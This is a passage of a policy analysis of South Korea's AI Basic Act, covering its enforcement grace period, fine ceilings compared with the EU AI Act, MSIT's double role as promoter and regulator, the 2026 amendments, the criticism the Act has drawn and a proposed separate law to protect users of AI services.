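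Lawyers describe the grace period's effect on corrective orders differently. Eichen warns that MSIT can still issue them, whereas Shin & Kim include them among the measures MSIT has suspended. Both can be right, because the Act still gives MSIT this power and MSIT has only announced that it will limit its use. A business is unlikely to receive an order in an ordinary case, but it would have little basis for arguing that MSIT lacked the power to issue one.

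The grace period can end in January 2027 at the earliest. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a fine under the Act or of any change to the grace period. On 29 October, Busan Ilbo still reported that the period would last at least one year.

### The same breach under EU law

Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps fines for breaches of the transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Comparisons with the EU often use the Act's highest penalty, €35 million or 7% of turnover, which applies to prohibited AI practices.

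For a company with a worldwide turnover of 1 trillion won, the EU ceiling is 3% of turnover, or 30 billion won, because that is slightly more than €15 million at mid-2026 exchange rates. The Korean ceiling is 30 million won, which is 0.003% of turnover and a thousandth of the EU maximum.

For small firms and start-ups, the EU caps fines at the lower of its two figures. A start-up with a turnover of 1 billion won would face a ceiling of 30 million won in the EU, the same as in Korea. Below that turnover, the Korean ceiling is higher. Regulators may fine well below these limits, but Korea's flat cap does least to deter the companies with the most users.

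### MSIT as promoter and regulator

The Act's main binding duties for AI businesses are in only six of its original 43 articles, Articles 31 to 36. Far more of the Act supports the industry. MSIT must run a shared training-data platform that private companies can normally use for free. The government must promote AI data centres and give small and medium-sized firms priority in its support programmes. Other provisions cover shared testing facilities, industrial clusters, recruitment from abroad and help with the cost of adopting AI. ITIF puts the government's AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025. It approves of most of these support measures but would drop the priority for small firms, because larger ones do most of the investing and exporting.

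MSIT runs much of this support. It also writes the guidelines, investigates breaches and decides when to start imposing fines. A ministry that wants Korean AI companies to grow has a reason to be lenient with them, especially when the benefits of growth are easier to count than the harms that enforcement prevents. But MSIT knows the technology, and a small firm may prefer to deal with one ministry.

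The amendments of 2026 suggest which job has moved faster. The National Assembly passed them on 30 December 2025, before the Act had even taken effect, and the parts that needed a revised decree started on 21 July 2026. As described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), they are mostly about promotion:

- public bodies must give priority consideration to AI products when they buy goods or services
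- disabled people, people aged 65 or over, jobseekers and several other groups can get help with the cost of AI products
- ministries can ask for investment in AI start-ups through a state-backed venture fund
- universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with government support.

MSIT published draft notices explaining the Act's duties, one on high-impact AI in March and one on the largest models in July, but had finalised neither by late October. Companies therefore had a working system for claiming support before they had final instructions on managing risk, though this may be because safety standards take longer to write than rules for subsidies.

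Lim and the co-authors asked whether the parts of the bills fit together, and the purchasing rule raises that question again. A supplier can qualify by having an industry association confirm that its product uses AI, but that confirmation does not cover safety. A supplier can now get a purchasing preference without the impact assessment that the Act's earlier preference rewards, although an assessed rival may still have the advantage. The two preferences do not contradict each other, but the new one rewards using AI whether or not the supplier has looked at the risks.

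### Too blunt, too weak or too early to enforce

The start-ups object mainly to uncertainty. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty, while a start-up may guess at its meaning or drop a product. A December 2025 survey by the industry group Startup Alliance found that 98% of 101 AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply, according to the Stimson Center. MSIT had not published its final guidelines at the time, so the figure is little evidence of readiness a year later. The September queries and the unfinished notices are better evidence that the problem has lasted.

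ITIF goes further and says that clearer paperwork would not be enough. It wants ministries to set measurable standards for each field and test how AI systems perform in use. This is a serious alternative for something like medical AI, where a regulator can count errors. It is less clear what measurement would replace a label telling people that a video is fake.

Some business requests would add duties. The Federation of Korean Industries wants the law to require developers to give safety information to the firms that build services on their models. At present, developers need only make an effort to do so, and a firm that cannot get the information may struggle to meet its own duties.

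Min argues that the government has made the regulatory side largely symbolic. Min cites the low fine and high compute threshold, and points out that the decree adds no new high-impact fields and lets many businesses rely on the developer's compliance. Min was writing about a draft from September 2025 and expected a grace period of several years, which MSIT has not announced. The point about fines still holds, because a large company could treat the fine as a minor cost if the maximum is $21,000.

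Civil society groups are more concerned with the people AI harms. In the Grok case, a label would let viewers know that an image was fake, but the person in it would still be humiliated. Korea's criminal law on sexual deepfakes does more for such victims than the Act does. A label would also do little for someone whose face or voice had been copied for fraud or impersonation.

These criticisms are compatible. Vague duties raise costs for businesses that try to comply, while low fines give others little financial reason to do so. Clarifying the duties would help with the first problem and raising the fines with the second, but raising the fines alone would punish companies for misreading rules that MSIT has not finished explaining.

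The best argument for the grace period is that fining a start-up under unfinished instructions would be unfair. MSIT says it wants to give companies time to adapt and to minimise disruption, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. The exception for serious harm still lets MSIT act in the worst cases. But the argument depends on MSIT using the time to finish the instructions. If the notices are still drafts in January 2027, it will have to extend the grace period or start enforcing duties that it has not fully explained.

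### What is still changing

MSIT began reviewing the Act two months after it took effect. In late March it set up a 50-member study group with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller working group began turning the proposals into draft articles in September, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). It is also considering AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, and physical AI such as robots. It may offer alternative versions of an article where the panels sharply disagree. MSIT planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026.

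Some of the decree's details are now settled, including the compute threshold, the thresholds for foreign firms and the kinds of label businesses can use. The main open questions are how to treat AI shared within a business group, how to divide responsibility for labelling between developers and service providers, and when fines will begin.

On 6 November, the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy adopted a framework for AI legislation. Members of the current National Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, as ZDNet Korea reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026). Under the framework, ministries should normally amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one, and should clarify businesses' duties rather than add to them. The government would still legislate quickly if misuse of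 AI posed a real threat to life, safety or basic rights that existing law could not handle.

A proposal presented on 30 November will test that policy. iNews24's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026) reports that researchers working with Korea's media and communications regulator outlined a separate law to protect users of AI services. It would restrict chatbot designs that encourage emotional dependence and require AI agents to check with users before important actions. Companies that broke its prohibitions or disobeyed orders would face penalties linked to their turnover. The researchers argue that one coherent law would protect people better than scattered amendments, while industry representatives fear overlapping rules. If the National Assembly adopted the proposal, Korea's toughest financial penalties for AI services could come from a law other than the AI Basic Act and a regulator other than MSIT.
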